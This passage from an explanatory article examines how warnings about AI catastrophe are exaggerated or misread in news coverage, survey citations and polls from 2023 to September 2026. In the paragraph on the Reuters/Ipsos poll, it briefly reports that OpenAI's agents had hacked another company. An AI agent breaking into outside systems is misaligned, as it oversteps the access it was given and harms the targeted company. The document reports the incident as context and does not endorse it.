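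Claims also become stronger as people repeat them. Amodei has given a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean either a dictatorship or extinction. But Russell told the Associated Press that the companies are warning of "a good chance that human life ends". Common Dreams wrote that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, but Amodei had announced a delay of at least six weeks.

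The survey result on priority can be misused in a different way. A campaigner can cite the 72% of researchers who want more safety research as support for a ban, although many of them do not even want slower progress. Showing that researchers support a ban would require asking them about one.

Opponents of regulation can cite the wide range of estimates as proof that there is no problem. But if half of a group of experts think the risk is zero and half think it is 10%, a government that can't tell who is right should act as if the risk were about 5%, which is enough to justify a good deal of research. Sunak drew roughly this conclusion when he mentioned the experts who expect no catastrophe and announced a safety institute anyway.

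News reports can also make a few dissenters look like half the field. The Herald wrote in 2023 that "other academics" found the one-sentence statement unhelpful, and quoted one of them, Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute. Her objection deserved space, and others shared it. But a reader who sees one scientist on each side will probably imagine an even split, even if the real division is 95 to 5. The same problem arises when a report uses Hubinger to represent everyone who works on AI. Journalists could fix both problems by adding a survey figure and its response rate.

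### Does hearing about a consensus change people's minds?

Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for climate change. In a typical experiment, a random half of the participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The others read something unrelated, and both groups then answer the same questions. Because the groups are random, a difference between their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the message.

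Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations. Belief in climate change and worry about it rose by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. Also telling some participants that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

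A message about AI would have to be weaker, because only seven in ten researchers say they want more safety research. People who had assumed that nearly all researchers want it might become less concerned.

In an experiment, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed people headlines about AI, some of them about catastrophic risk. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. This is evidence against the fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, though legislators may react differently. Field's experiment with short passages about AI risk, described earlier, found only a slight shift that could have been due to chance. Neither experiment included information about how many researchers agree, so the effect of a consensus message about AI is still uncertain.

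The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 can't settle it either. Ipsos questioned 1,277 American adults online over four days, ending on 20 September, 12 days after Coxon's post. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first. Fifty-five percent said a slowdown in AI development would be good, and 13% said it would be bad. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, 64% said AI was developing "too fast".

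In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight, but this doesn't establish that the warnings persuaded them. People who already distrust AI may be more likely to follow such news. Many respondents would also have had a data centre planned nearby or heard over the summer that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. The poll had no comparison group that had missed the experts' warnings, so the effect of the warnings can't be separated from these other influences.

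Americans also favoured a slowdown long before Coxon resigned. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of July 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. Its wording differed from that of the September 2026 poll, so opinion has not necessarily softened since. The 2023 poll came two months after the one-sentence statement, but the majority in September 2026 clearly did not depend on that month's warnings.

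Reuters/Ipsos asked one of its questions in both August and September. The share of respondents who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39%. If the two polls were about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points. An effect as small as those in the climate experiments would be hard to distinguish from chance, since a tenth of a standard deviation shifts the responses to an evenly split question by about four points. The warnings may therefore have changed some minds without the polls detecting it.
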